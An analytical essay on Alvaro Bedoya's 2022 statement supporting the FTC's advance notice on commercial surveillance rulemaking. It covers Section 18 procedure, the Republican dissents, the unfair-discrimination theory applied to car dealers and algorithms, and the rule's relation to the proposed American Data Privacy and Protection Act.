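# Alvaro Bedoya's 2022 statement on the FTC's commercial surveillance rulemaking

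## The 2022 notice and Bedoya's case for asking broad questions

On 11 August 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, voted 3–2 to ask the public whether it should write rules on how companies collect, use and secure personal data. The document it approved, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a list of questions that comes before any draft of a rule. All five commissioners wrote accompanying statements. Alvaro Bedoya, who voted yes, used his to defend the breadth of the questions and to name four subjects on which he most wanted comments. He also promised not to vote for any rule that overlapped with the privacy bill then before Congress if that bill became law.

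Bedoya, the newest of the five commissioners, had joined in May 2022 after working on privacy as a Senate staffer and then running the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school. The FTC announced the vote the same day. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter voted with Bedoya, and the two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented.

### Section 5 and its weak penalties

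The United States has no general privacy statute, so the FTC relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC set out this unfairness test in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote it into the act in 1994.

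Section 5 is a standard that FTC lawyers apply to one set of facts at a time, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress. It does not specifically require companies to ask for consent or let customers delete their data. FTC lawyers have applied it in hundreds of privacy and security cases, beginning in 1998 with the website GeoCities. Later cases concerned software that secretly switched on the webcams of leased computers, and Twitter's use of phone numbers collected for account security to target advertisements. Most companies settle, so courts have said little about how far the standard reaches.

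The penalties are weak. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally pays no fine. The FTC can order it to stop, and fines follow only if it disobeys the order. For a long time the agency could also ask federal courts to make a company give money back under Section 13(b) of the act, but the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that Section 13(b) does not allow monetary relief. To get money back now, the FTC must take the slower path of obtaining an administrative order and then bringing a second case, in which it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

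Once the FTC has defined a practice as unfair or deceptive in a rule, it can seek civil penalties from a first offender who knew, or should have known, that the rule forbade the practice. The maximum at the time was $46,517 per violation, according to *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had long pressed for such a rule. The FTC also argued that an order to improve security does nothing for people whose data a hacker has already taken, that some harms are hard to measure in money, and that it lacks the staff to pursue every report of bad practice. The argument about fines is the strongest because it rests on the text of the statute and doesn't depend on predicting how companies will behave.

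### How the FTC makes a rule under Section 18

Between 1963 and 1975 the FTC ran 35 rulemaking proceedings on the strength of a general clause in its statute, according to *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission*, by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. In 1975 the Magnuson-Moss Act gave the agency an explicit power, Section 18, to "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive. Congress attached more procedure than most agencies face, and added to it in 1980 and 1994. Title 15 of the U.S. Code now lays down this order, with the cost-benefit analyses coming from a companion provision, Section 22:

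1. **Advance notice.** The FTC publishes a brief description of the area of inquiry, its objectives and the "possible regulatory alternatives under consideration", and invites responses. It sends the notice to one committee in each house of Congress.
2. **Proposed rule.** The FTC publishes the exact text, with any alternatives and its reasons, after giving the same committees 30 days' warning. It may do this only if it has reason to believe that the practices are prevalent: either it has already issued cease-and-desist orders against them, or other information points to "a widespread pattern". For a new rule it must also publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives.
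3. **Informal hearing.** Interested people may present their views. They may cross-examine witnesses only on disputed issues of material fact, and only as far as the FTC thinks full disclosure requires. The presiding officer then recommends a decision.
4. **Final rule.** The FTC must explain how prevalent the practices are, in what way they are unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy, including small businesses and consumers.
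5. **Court review.** Any interested person has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The court must set the rule aside if substantial evidence in the record does not support it, or if the FTC left out a procedure that the law required and the omission did harm.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC used this process to update old rules but started no new ones from 1980 until its interest revived in 2021. A finished privacy rule would have been the first entirely new rule of its kind in decades.

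### What the FTC asked

The FTC defined commercial surveillance as "the collection, aggregation, analysis, retention, transfer, or monetization of consumer data" and of information companies derive directly from that data. The definition covers the data people provide when they sign up for a service and the much larger amount companies collect while people browse. "Consumer" includes workers and businesses. Phillips objected that the definition covers any collection or use of consumer data, and he was right about its reach, since it includes even a corner shop's mailing list. He also called the word "surveillance" an "academic pejorative". However, the definition sets the scope of the inquiry and does not make everything it covers unlawful.

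The 95 questions fall into these groups:

| Subject | Questions | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consumers | 1–12 | Which harms do people fail to notice? |
| Children and teenagers | 13–23 | Does parental consent protect children's privacy? |
| Costs and benefits | 24–29 | What would it cost to write no rule? |
| Whether to make rules | 30 | Are existing law and self-regulation enough? |
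| Data security | 31–36 | Should companies have to encrypt data? |
| Collection, use, retention and transfer | 37–52 | Should companies collect only what a service needs? |
| Automated decision-making systems | 53–64 | How common are algorithmic errors? |
| Discrimination | 65–72 | How should the FTC measure it? |
| Consent | 73–82 | Should rules forbid some practices even where people agree to them? |
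| Notice, transparency and disclosure | 83–93 | Should outside auditors check what companies do? |
| Remedies | 94 | Should a rule list specific remedies? |
| Obsolescence | 95 | How can a rule survive changes in business models? |

Some of these questions are modest, but others are broad. In question 39, the FTC asked whether it should stop companies that offer search, finance, healthcare or social media from owning businesses that engage in practices such as personalised advertising. The agency also said the notice "does not delineate a boundary on the issues" open for comment and does not constrain what the agency might later propose. It added that even if no rule followed, the comments would improve its enforcement work and might help Congress.

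### Bedoya's statement in outline

Bedoya began by writing that the United States leads the world in technology and in the data economy but is "almost alone" in lacking meaningful protections. He wrote that it has no modern data security law, no baseline privacy rule for consumers and no civil rights protections fit for the digital age. He then turned to Phillips, whom he called a friend, and answered the charge that the FTC was acting as a legislature and outside its jurisdiction.

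Bedoya then gave a short history of Section 18 to counter the view, common among lawyers, that the Magnuson-Moss procedure is too cumbersome to use. He cited research by Kurt Walters, a former law clerk of Slaughter's, to show that in the decade after 1975 people saw the act as "substantially increasing the agency's rulemaking powers". He called the later amendments "modest" and said that the law now gives the FTC a clear roadmap, which the agency would follow "to the letter".

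Bedoya then discussed his hopes for the privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and made the promise about overlapping rules. Next he listed his four priorities: discrimination, the mental health of children and teenagers, fraud against communities that do not speak English, and biometrics. He closed by thanking colleagues and staff, telling the two Republicans that he would still seek their input, and asking the public to write in.

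"Modest" understates what Congress did in 1980. It created the advance notice requirement and barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising in the proceeding then pending "or in any substantially similar proceeding". The bar is still in the U.S. Code, though Bedoya did not mention it. In question 21 of the notice, the FTC asked about limits on personalised advertising to children, and it is at least arguable whether such a rule would count as "substantially similar".

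### The dispute over breadth

Phillips thought an advance notice should tell people roughly what rule is coming, so that they can send evidence about it. He wrote that this one gave "no clue what rules the FTC might ultimately adopt". People asked for the costs and benefits of any data practice, and of any possible rule about it, have nothing definite to measure. He suggested that the FTC might get usable figures if it asked instead about the information that exercise apps collect, or about a rule limiting those apps' use of outside analytics companies. He also pointed out that the notice had six questions on data security, a subject on which the FTC had brought around 80 cases in twenty years, while an earlier notice solely about fraudsters who impersonate governments and businesses had thirteen.

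Bedoya replied that the FTC was "just asking questions, exactly as Congress has directed us to do", and that "[a]t this most preliminary step, breadth is a feature, not a bug". He said the agency needed a wide range of comments to decide whether to go further, and that "much more process" lay ahead.

Bedoya's account of the sequence is correct, and it answers much of the complaint. The notice's questions don't bind anyone. If the FTC went on, it would have to publish the exact text of a rule, take comments again and offer a hearing, so companies would have a chance to oppose the rule before it applied to them. A later court ruling supports Bedoya on this point. In *National Automobile Dealers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2025) acknowledged that an advance notice gives only "limited notice".

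The same ruling also gives a reason to treat the advance notice as more than "just asking questions." Higginbotham and one colleague on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down an FTC rule on car dealers because the agency had skipped the advance notice. They reasoned that dealers might have used it to take part earlier and more fully, and that this might have changed the final rule. The third judge dissented, arguing that the dealers had been through years of roundtables and comments and had not shown that the missing notice harmed them. If early comments can change a rule, the quality of the questions matters. Bedoya never addressed Phillips's practical worry that very broad questions bring in many comments but little evidence on any one practice. That worry is serious under Section 18, because a court tests the finished rule against the record.

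A better argument for asking broad questions, which Bedoya did not make, is that a broad notice makes it harder to object later that the rule covers subjects the agency never gave notice of. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak later raised that objection to the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions, as the Eighth Circuit recorded in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), though the court decided the case on another ground.

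Phillips's second charge was that the notice broke the law. Section 18 requires an advance notice to state objectives and possible alternatives, and in his view these were "just not there". The FTC had partly answered him in a footnote, saying it was "wary of committing now, even preliminarily, to any regulatory approach" and that the questions touched on various options. Phillips overstated his case on alternatives. The questions raise several, such as encryption requirements, limits on collecting more data than a service needs, limits on how long companies keep it, certification, opt-outs and outside audits, and the statute requires only "possible" alternatives. He had a stronger case on objectives. The FTC said it wanted to build a public record and to protect Americans from unfair or deceptive practices, but any consultation is meant to build a public record, and protecting people from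 those practices is already the purpose of Section 5. The notice probably still meets the requirements of Section 18, because Congress set a low standard.

Bedoya's reply does not resolve this problem. He cited the 1980 law for his claim that Congress directed the FTC to ask questions, but that law also told the agency to state its objectives and alternatives.

Wilson objected on different grounds, pointing out that the FTC may propose a rule only against practices it has reason to believe are prevalent. She said the notice "wanders far afield" of areas where the FTC had clear evidence of prevalence. Phillips added that the cases the FTC cited had little in common. One concerned a man who posted intimate photographs and charged for taking them down, and another concerned a company whose tenant-screening reports were inaccurate. But the prevalence requirement applies to the proposed rule,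 and the FTC had not reached that stage. Asking the public which practices are prevalent, as the FTC did in question 3, is a sensible way to find out. Bedoya's point about timing is therefore a good answer to Wilson for August 2022, but it would no longer have been one once the FTC proposed a rule, because the FTC would then have needed evidence for each practice it meant to forbid.

Wilson also objected to the FTC's changes to its own procedures a year earlier, in *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021). The majority said it was cutting "self-imposed red tape". According to the Congressional Research Service, the changes included letting the chair choose the chief presiding officer for the hearings or take the role personally. Wilson thought the changes reduced public input and gave Khan too much control. Bedoya was not on the Commission for that vote and said nothing about it. His pledge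 to follow the law "to the letter" does not answer her objection, which was about safeguards the agency had adopted voluntarily and then removed.

The pledge did name the right standard, and courts have since held the FTC to it strictly. The Eighth Circuit struck down the click-to-cancel rule, which Bedoya had voted for, because the agency never issued the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The FTC had first estimated that the rule would cost the economy too little to require one, and it did not issue the analysis after an administrative judge found otherwise.

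The remaining charge was that the FTC was making itself a legislature. On 30 June 2022, six weeks before the vote, the Supreme Court had decided *West Virginia v. EPA*. It applied the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency could not do so for power-plant guidelines that relied partly on shifting electricity generation from one kind of source to another. Phillips said the FTC was "next up to the plate". The FTC had never brought a case alleging that targeted advertising is unfair, and had never found facial recognition or automated decision-making unfair in themselves, yet it was asking whether to restrict all of them. It seemed to Phillips to be searching for authority, because question 62 asked which legal theories would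 support limits on automated systems in targeted advertising.

Bedoya did not mention *West Virginia*. He came closest when he remarked that the 1975 act made the FTC's rulemaking authority explicit. Slaughter gave a full answer, writing that Congress had granted the power in plain words and that the FTC had been defining unfair and deceptive practices for nearly a century. She added that the power is limited, because a rule can cover only conduct that the agency could already have challenged under Section 5: "We cannot invent the law here." On the size of the industry, she noted that the FTC's existing franchise rule governs a sector with more than 8 million workers and over 3 per cent of US output.

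Slaughter's answer is strong against the claim that the FTC may not write data rules at all, but neither dissenter made that claim. Phillips would have supported a notice on data security, and Wilson had earlier been willing to consider a privacy rulemaking if Congress kept failing to act. The answer is weaker as a defence of the boldest ideas on the list. The Environmental Protection Agency also had an express power, to regulate emissions from power plants, and it lost because of how it tried to use that power. The Eighth Circuit has since criticised the FTC for importing Section 5's general standards into what it called Section 18's "more circumscribed rulemaking process". The remark was not the basis of its decision, but it counts against the idea that the agency can write a rule about anything it can litigate.

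The answer therefore depends on which rule the FTC had in mind. About 80 cases would have supported a requirement to secure personal data, but none would have supported a ban on targeted advertising. Bedoya could fairly say that courts don't strike down questions, and that the FTC could settle the matter once it had a rule to defend. But because the agency had included both ideas in the same notice and ruled out neither, its critics could judge the whole project by the possible ban.

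## What Bedoya hoped the rule would do, above all about algorithmic discrimination

Bedoya wanted the rulemaking to stay focused on people "most at risk of being left behind by new technology". He explained more of his reasoning a month after the vote, in a speech to the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body (*Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, 2022). He rejected the idea that privacy is a luxury. His examples were Harriet Tubman, who could do her work only because she evaded detection, and gay men and women in the twentieth century who kept their jobs by hiding their private lives.

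In his August statement, Bedoya applied this aim to four subjects: discrimination (questions 65–72), the mental health of children and teenagers (question 17), fraud against people who do not speak English (question 58) and biometrics (questions 37–38). He had already decided that the FTC "must act" on discrimination, but he mostly asked for information on the other three.

### Teenagers, languages and biometrics

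Question 17 concerned features that keep people online longer, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. The FTC asked whether it is unfair for a company to use them on teenagers despite evidence linking them to depression, anxiety, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Bedoya pointed to research in which teenagers, particularly girls, who spent more than two or three hours a day on social media had higher rates of depression and thoughts of self-harm. But he called the research "still developing" and cited a paper by the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski that criticised one of his own sources. In September he said that social media does not always hurt the average teenage user. This caveat matters legally because the unfairness test depends on injury, and a correlation alone can't show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time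 on it.

Bedoya wrote that fraudsters disproportionately target many non-English-speaking communities offline, and that he feared the problem was worse online. He wanted to know how rules might help both the FTC and private companies stop this fraud. In the speech, he admitted that the FTC's own ability to find fraud in other languages was "not where it should be". He said the agency would start recording the language of the illegal conduct it pursued, and that he would question social media companies about their capacity to remove scams in languages other than English.

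Biometric technology identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. Bedoya worried about systems that work at a distance, because they make it harder to move in public with any privacy. The FTC asked which biometric data companies collect, whether people know about it, and whether to limit practices that use it. In the September speech, Bedoya listed location data instead of biometrics. He had worked on a bill against stalking apps more than a decade earlier. He pointed out that a phone's location can reveal a visit to an addiction clinic, a cancer centre or a family lawyer.

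### What the FTC asked about automated decisions

Questions 53–64 were about automated decision-making systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The FTC asked how common errors are, how to measure them, and whether companies trust the results too much. It asked who gains and loses from these systems, and whether companies should have to certify that theirs are accurate. It also asked what companies would use instead if a rule restricted them, since the alternative might make more mistakes. Two questions were about the legal obstacles posed by the First Amendment and by Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post.

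In question 60, the FTC asked whether to forbid or limit systems that produce outcomes violating Section 5. Phillips took this to mean the agency was considering whether to stop AI development. That was an exaggeration, because the question covered only outcomes that were already unlawful.

In Question 67, the FTC went further and asked whether to bar or limit any system that produces discrimination, whatever data or process lies behind the result. It asked because software can treat groups differently without using race or sex, by relying on a proxy, a permitted fact that tends to go with a protected trait. The FTC's example was lenders that consider an applicant's education, which an investigation suggested might disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. A rule that only forbade companies to enter race into a formula would not cover this practice.

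The FTC left much open in the rest of questions 65–72. It asked how to measure discrimination and how to treat people who belong to more than one protected group, such as Black women. It also asked whether to protect groups that current law does not, such as homeless people and rural residents, and whether to cover housing, jobs and credit, where Congress had already legislated. In question 71, it asked whether its unfairness power allowed it to write antidiscrimination rules at all.

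### Bedoya's argument and Phillips's objections

Bedoya thought that the answer to question 71 was clearly yes. His argument has four steps:

1. Congress defined unfairness by the injury a practice causes, whatever the subject.
2. Discrimination can cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.
3. The civil rights statutes leave gaps. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on employment, applies to employers and employment agencies but not directly to companies that sell them hiring technology. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act mainly covers creditors.
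4. The FTC therefore may use its unfairness power against discrimination, and should.

Bedoya's argument is ambiguous about what counts as discrimination. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, such as refusing to consider women for a job, from disparate impact, such as a height requirement that excludes more women than men. Bedoya wrote about a business that injures someone "because of who they are", which sounds like disparate treatment. But he also quoted Khan's view that the FTC should assess both kinds under its unfairness power.

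Phillips made four objections in August. He developed them in October in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2022), after the majority brought a discrimination charge against the car dealer Passport.

He argued against the first step that Congress bans discrimination explicitly when it wants to, and that the FTC Act never mentions it. Bedoya replied in September that Section 5 "says nothing about privacy or data security" either. This is a good reply, especially to Phillips, who began his October dissent by praising the FTC's use of its unfairness authority against poor data security. The specific laws against discrimination that Congress passed later don't help Phillips much, because Congress also passed specific laws on privacy, such as the one protecting children under 13 online, and the FTC went on applying Section 5 to privacy in general.

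Phillips's next objection, that the act names no protected groups, is harder to answer. Title VII lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Phillips argued that the FTC could use Section 5 to condemn a disparity based on qualifications or customer loyalty. The unfairness test excludes many such cases, because most of them cause little injury or bring benefits that outweigh it. But the FTC would have to look beyond that test, to civil rights law, to explain why losing a loan because of one's race is a different kind of wrong from losing it because of one's postcode.

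Congress provided in 1994 that the FTC may consider established public policies as evidence of unfairness, but may not make them the "primary basis" for its decision. The FTC therefore could not find discrimination unfair just because civil rights law condemns it. It would have to prove the injury and weigh it against the benefits, using civil rights policy as supporting evidence. It would have less of that evidence for homeless people and rural residents, because it described them as groups that current law does not protect.

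Phillips also challenged the third step, arguing that Congress chose particular sectors for its discrimination laws, while Section 5 covers most of the economy. He considered what Bedoya called gaps to be "in fact lines drawn by the legislature". Whether he was right depends on the gap. When Congress left a group or a type of claim out of a statute, it may well have meant to. Congress is less likely to have deliberately exempted companies that sell résumé-ranking software in 1964, because such software did not exist then.

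The last objection concerned disparate impact. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Phillips concluded that Section 5 does not meet this standard. He dismissed the point about consequences too quickly, since the whole unfairness test is about what a practice does to consumers. The problem for Bedoya is that the Court was interpreting a law that already banned discrimination, and whether Section 5 does so is the point in dispute.

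Phillips had a better argument about defences. Under the Fair Housing Act, a defendant whose neutral policy has unequal effects can show that the policy serves a legitimate need, and then wins unless the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The unfairness test has no such step, so the FTC could find that a policy served a legitimate need and had no less discriminatory alternative, but was still unlawful because its harms outweighed its benefits. Section 5 could therefore forbid conduct that the specialised laws allow.

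A rule could have answered part of this criticism by making clear to companies what the law required. Section 18 requires the FTC to define unlawful practices "with specificity", so the rule could have listed the protected groups, named the sectors it covered and included a defence for legitimate business needs. But the commissioners would still have been making choices that Congress had made in every earlier discrimination statute, which was Phillips's more fundamental objection.

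### Whether discrimination belongs in a privacy rule

Phillips thought the notice strayed far from traditional privacy concerns. Bedoya answered by citing the Fair Information Practices, principles that a federal committee drew up in 1973 for government computer records. The committee wanted organisations to use information only for the purpose they had collected it for, and to let people see and correct their records so that decisions about their "qualifications, character, rights, opportunities, or benefits" would be accurate and fair. Governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development endorsed similar principles for companies in 1980, and Congress wrote many of them into American privacy statutes.

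Bedoya concluded from this history that privacy has long included whether data is used fairly, as well as how it is collected. He gave the example of people who say that exam-monitoring software did not recognise their faces because they are Black. If they agreed to the camera, a rule about consent to collection would not help them.

This is a convincing case for asking about discrimination in a notice on commercial data, but it adds little to the argument that the FTC has the legal power to act. The 1973 committee made recommendations, and the passage on fairness concerned accurate decisions about individuals. A system with accurate records on everyone can still produce worse results for one group than for another.

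### Two examples

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks résumés, and the tool has learned from past hiring to score women below equally qualified men. The FTC cited press reports of employers' systems that had learned to favor men. The women lose interviews and pay, which is a substantial injury. They can't reasonably avoid it, because they don't know which tool an employer uses or how it scored them. The tool saves time, but marking down equally good candidates doesn't help employers hire better people. On these facts, the tool meets all three parts of the unfairness test.

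The FTC would still face an argument about who counts as a consumer. The notice included workers, but a job applicant neither buys the tool nor chooses it, and Phillips denied that the FTC Act covers every part of the employment relationship that involves data. The gap in Title VII is also narrower than it seems, because an applicant may be able to bring a claim against the employer that relied on the tool even if she can't bring one against the vendor. An FTC case, though, could correct the tool for all of the vendor's customers at once.

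The case is harder if the tool ignores sex but marks down people with gaps in their employment, which more women than men have because they took time out to raise children. If gaps do predict poor performance, the tool benefits employers. Under Title VII, an employer could argue that the criterion was job-related and necessary to the business. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to weigh the benefit to employers against the injury to women, and Congress gave it no further guidance on how to do that.

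Phillips wrote that under the majority's theory, an algorithm that shows concert adverts more often to music lovers "would constitute illegal discrimination" against everyone else. It would not, because the practice meets no part of the unfairness test. People who miss an advert for a concert they don't want suffer no substantial injury, they can easily look up concerts themselves, and advertisers and music lovers both benefit.

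The same kind of algorithm could do serious harm if it showed adverts for well-paid jobs mostly to men. Women would lose opportunities without learning that the adverts existed. The unfairness test distinguishes this case from the concert adverts without needing a list of protected groups, which supports Bedoya. However, Phillips's example shows how much depends on the commissioners' judgement. Many cases fall between concert tickets and jobs, and a company could not learn from the statute which of them the FTC would pursue.

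### How the theory has fared

The FTC tried out the theory in enforcement before it had any rule. In March 2022, before Bedoya arrived, it settled with the car dealer Napleton. Khan and Slaughter wanted to add a charge of unfair discrimination, but the four commissioners deadlocked, according to the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, in which the agency abandoned the theory in 2026. When Bedoya joined the commission, he gave Khan and Slaughter a third vote.

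In October 2022, the FTC charged the car dealer Passport with discrimination under Section 5, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Passport added a standard two percentage points to the interest on loans it arranged, and let staff reduce this for certain reasons, such as a competing offer. It did not follow its own procedures for checking those reductions. The FTC alleged that, over three years, Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers $235 more. The FTC's three Democratic commissioners called the discrimination charge a "straightforward application of Section 5". The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) believed that no agency had ever used a power over unfair or deceptive practices against discrimination in this way.

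Phillips supported the other charges, including one under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for the same loans. He called the unfairness charge "gratuitous" because it brought no extra remedy. He also found a flaw in how the majority had applied the test. The company's conduct was letting staff set prices without proper checks, but the majority treated the result, a higher average cost, as the conduct. This makes the test too easy to meet, because flexible pricing may have benefits but a racial disparity in itself has none. The FTC could have avoided the problem by charging the unchecked discretion as the unfair practice and weighing any savings to customers against the disparity.

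Two more complaints with such charges followed, against Rhinelander Auto Center in October 2023 and FloatMe in January 2024. A case against Coulter Motor Company came in August 2024. In *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) wrote that Coulter had unlawfully imposed higher costs on Latino customers than on similar white customers.

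The two Republicans who had since joined the Commission dissented from the unfairness charge. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, mocked the idea that Congress had passed the country's broadest antidiscrimination law in 1938 without anyone noticing until 2022. He asked why people had struggled so hard for civil rights laws if the FTC could already ban any discrimination it chose. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, warned that managers might bring race into everyday decisions to avoid being held liable on the basis of statistics. Both supported the charge under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although Ferguson doubted whether even that law covers disparate impact.

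The next day the FTC filed a similar case against another dealer, Asbury, but left out the unfairness charge. Ferguson (2024) pointed out that Coulter had settled while Asbury intended to fight, and inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. The FTC may instead have left the charge out to keep the case simple, as lawyers often do with duplicate charges in contested cases. Either way, no court ruled on the theory. Passport and Coulter were poor tests of Bedoya's argument about gaps, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already covered the lending in both.

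The closest ruling came from a federal district court in Texas in 2023, in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had announced in 2022 that it would treat discrimination as unfair under a 2010 statute whose definition of unfairness Congress had taken from the FTC Act. The court held that the bureau had exceeded its authority. As Holyoak recounted, the court applied the major questions doctrine and looked for clear permission from Congress, but found no mention of protected groups or disparate impact in the unfairness provision. It also noted that Congress had dealt with discrimination in separate sections and had given the bureau the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to enforce, which showed that Congress knew how to grant such a power.

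The bureau appealed, and a district court's decision does not bind other courts. One of the court's reasons also applies only partly to the FTC, because Section 5 has no equivalent to the contrast between separate sections of the 2010 statute. But Congress gave the FTC, too, the power to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the two definitions of unfairness are nearly identical. An FTC rule against algorithmic discrimination across the economy would therefore probably have been in serious trouble in court. A narrower rule against intentional discrimination by hiring-software vendors would have avoided the dispute over disparate impact, but the FTC would still have had to show that Section 5 covers discrimination at all.

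The FTC then reversed its position. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in July the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, dropped the credit discrimination charge against Asbury. In the 2026 policy statement the FTC said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact*, the agency also agreed to modify some obligations it had placed on Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter.

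The policy statement repeats most of Phillips's objections and adds that Congress would not have passed a law to fill gaps decades before it passed the laws that contain those gaps. This is a weak argument against Bedoya, who claimed that Section 5 is a general standard. A general law can apply to conduct that later, narrower laws don't cover, as Section 5 does with privacy. The statement does not bind the FTC, so a future majority could return to Bedoya's reading. But it would have to defend that reading against the agency's published argument that Congress never gave the FTC this power.

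## Whether the rule would compete with a federal privacy law

Congress could have settled the argument over the FTC's power by passing a statute, and in the summer of 2022 it seemed close to doing so. On 20 July, three weeks before the FTC's vote, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53–2 to send the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) to the full House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The bill would have created the general privacy law that the United States lacks. All five commissioners wanted Congress to pass such a law, but they disagreed about whether starting the FTC's own rulemaking would hurt the bill's chances.

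An agency's rule can substitute for a statute when the agency acts because Congress has not. It can also complement a statute by covering matters the statute leaves out. But it can hinder legislation if legislators treat the agency's work as a reason to delay or drop their own.

### What Bedoya promised

Bedoya called the ADPPA "the strongest privacy bill that has ever been this close to passing" and hoped it would pass soon. He wrote that the notice would not interfere with the bill and promised that, if it became law, he would not vote for "any rule that overlaps with it." He concluded that the FTC's process was no reason to delay the bill.

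Bedoya was in effect offering the rule as a substitute for a federal privacy law if Congress failed to pass one, and as a complement if Congress succeeded. He did not use the word "complement" himself. Slaughter called the FTC's work "complementary" to that of Congress, and she meant partly that the public comments would help legislators write a better law.

The promise bound only Bedoya's own vote, although in August 2022 Khan and Slaughter could not have outvoted the two Republicans without him. It applied only if the ADPPA became law, so it did not cover any later bill. Bedoya also did not define "overlaps", which could be read narrowly, to cover only a rule that regulates the same conduct as the statute, or broadly, to cover any rule that deals with the same subject, such as children's data.

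Even so, Bedoya promised a restraint that the bill did not require. Section 404 of the version that the committee formally reported that December (the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022)) provided that nothing in the act would limit the FTC's authority under other laws. The FTC could therefore have issued its own privacy rules under Section 18 even after the ADPPA took effect.

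### What the other commissioners thought

Khan promised less, committing to a review but not to any result. In her statement, which the FTC published with the notice, she wrote that if Congress passed a strong law, the agency "would be able to reassess" whether to continue.

Slaughter preferred a statute, partly because she wanted Congress to give the FTC more money and a faster way of making rules. But she doubted Congress would pass one, and cited a news report from the week before about the "daunting roadblocks" the bill faced. She thought the worst outcome would be "that we never get started and Congress never passes a law," rather than that the FTC would start work and Congress would then pass one. This is a sound argument about risk, as long as starting the rulemaking does not itself make a law less likely. Starting would waste some staff time if Congress then acted, but waiting would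 lose years if it didn't, because a Section 18 rule takes so long to make.

Phillips thought that national privacy law should come from Congress rather than the FTC. He also thought the timing created a legal problem, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* the Supreme Court had treated Congress's repeated decisions not to enact a similar programme as evidence against the Environmental Protection Agency's authority. On that reasoning, the failure of a privacy bill would weaken the FTC's claim to authority, though Slaughter saw such a failure as the best reason for the FTC to act.

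Phillips's point has some force, but it depends on whether a bill fails because legislators reject limits on data collection. Legislators may instead agree on the limits but disagree about whether to displace state law, and the 53–2 vote suggests that many members of the House accepted the limits.

Wilson was the most enthusiastic about the ADPPA. She wrote that the bill's momentum played "a significant role" in her vote against the notice, because she was "gravely concerned" that opponents would use the notice as an excuse to derail the bill. Bedoya's promise seems meant to address this fear. It would have reassured someone worried about two sets of rules, but it could not stop the bill's opponents from arguing that the FTC was already dealing with the problem.

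The notice also risked annoying the bill's supporters. Bedoya praised Frank Pallone, Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Roger Wicker for their work on the ADPPA. A year earlier, McMorris Rodgers and Wicker, both Republicans, had written an article with Phillips headlined "FTC must leave privacy legislating to Congress". But nine Democratic senators had urged the FTC in September 2021 to use all its tools, and had described rulemaking and legislation as "parallel" efforts.

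### What the bill would have left for the FTC

The ADPPA would have done much of what Bedoya wanted on discrimination and biometrics. It would have left the FTC to do most of the work on teenagers' mental health and nearly all of the work on fraud in languages other than English.

The ADPPA's central provision was on data minimisation, the principle that companies should handle no more data than they need. A company could have collected, used or transferred personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. These included repairing faults, preventing fraud and, for adults who had not opted out, targeted advertising. An FTC rule on data minimisation would have overlapped with this provision on any reading. So would a ban on targeted advertising, because the bill expressly allowed such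 advertising. If the ADPPA had passed, Bedoya would have had to give up the ban, which was the idea in the notice that alarmed Phillips most.

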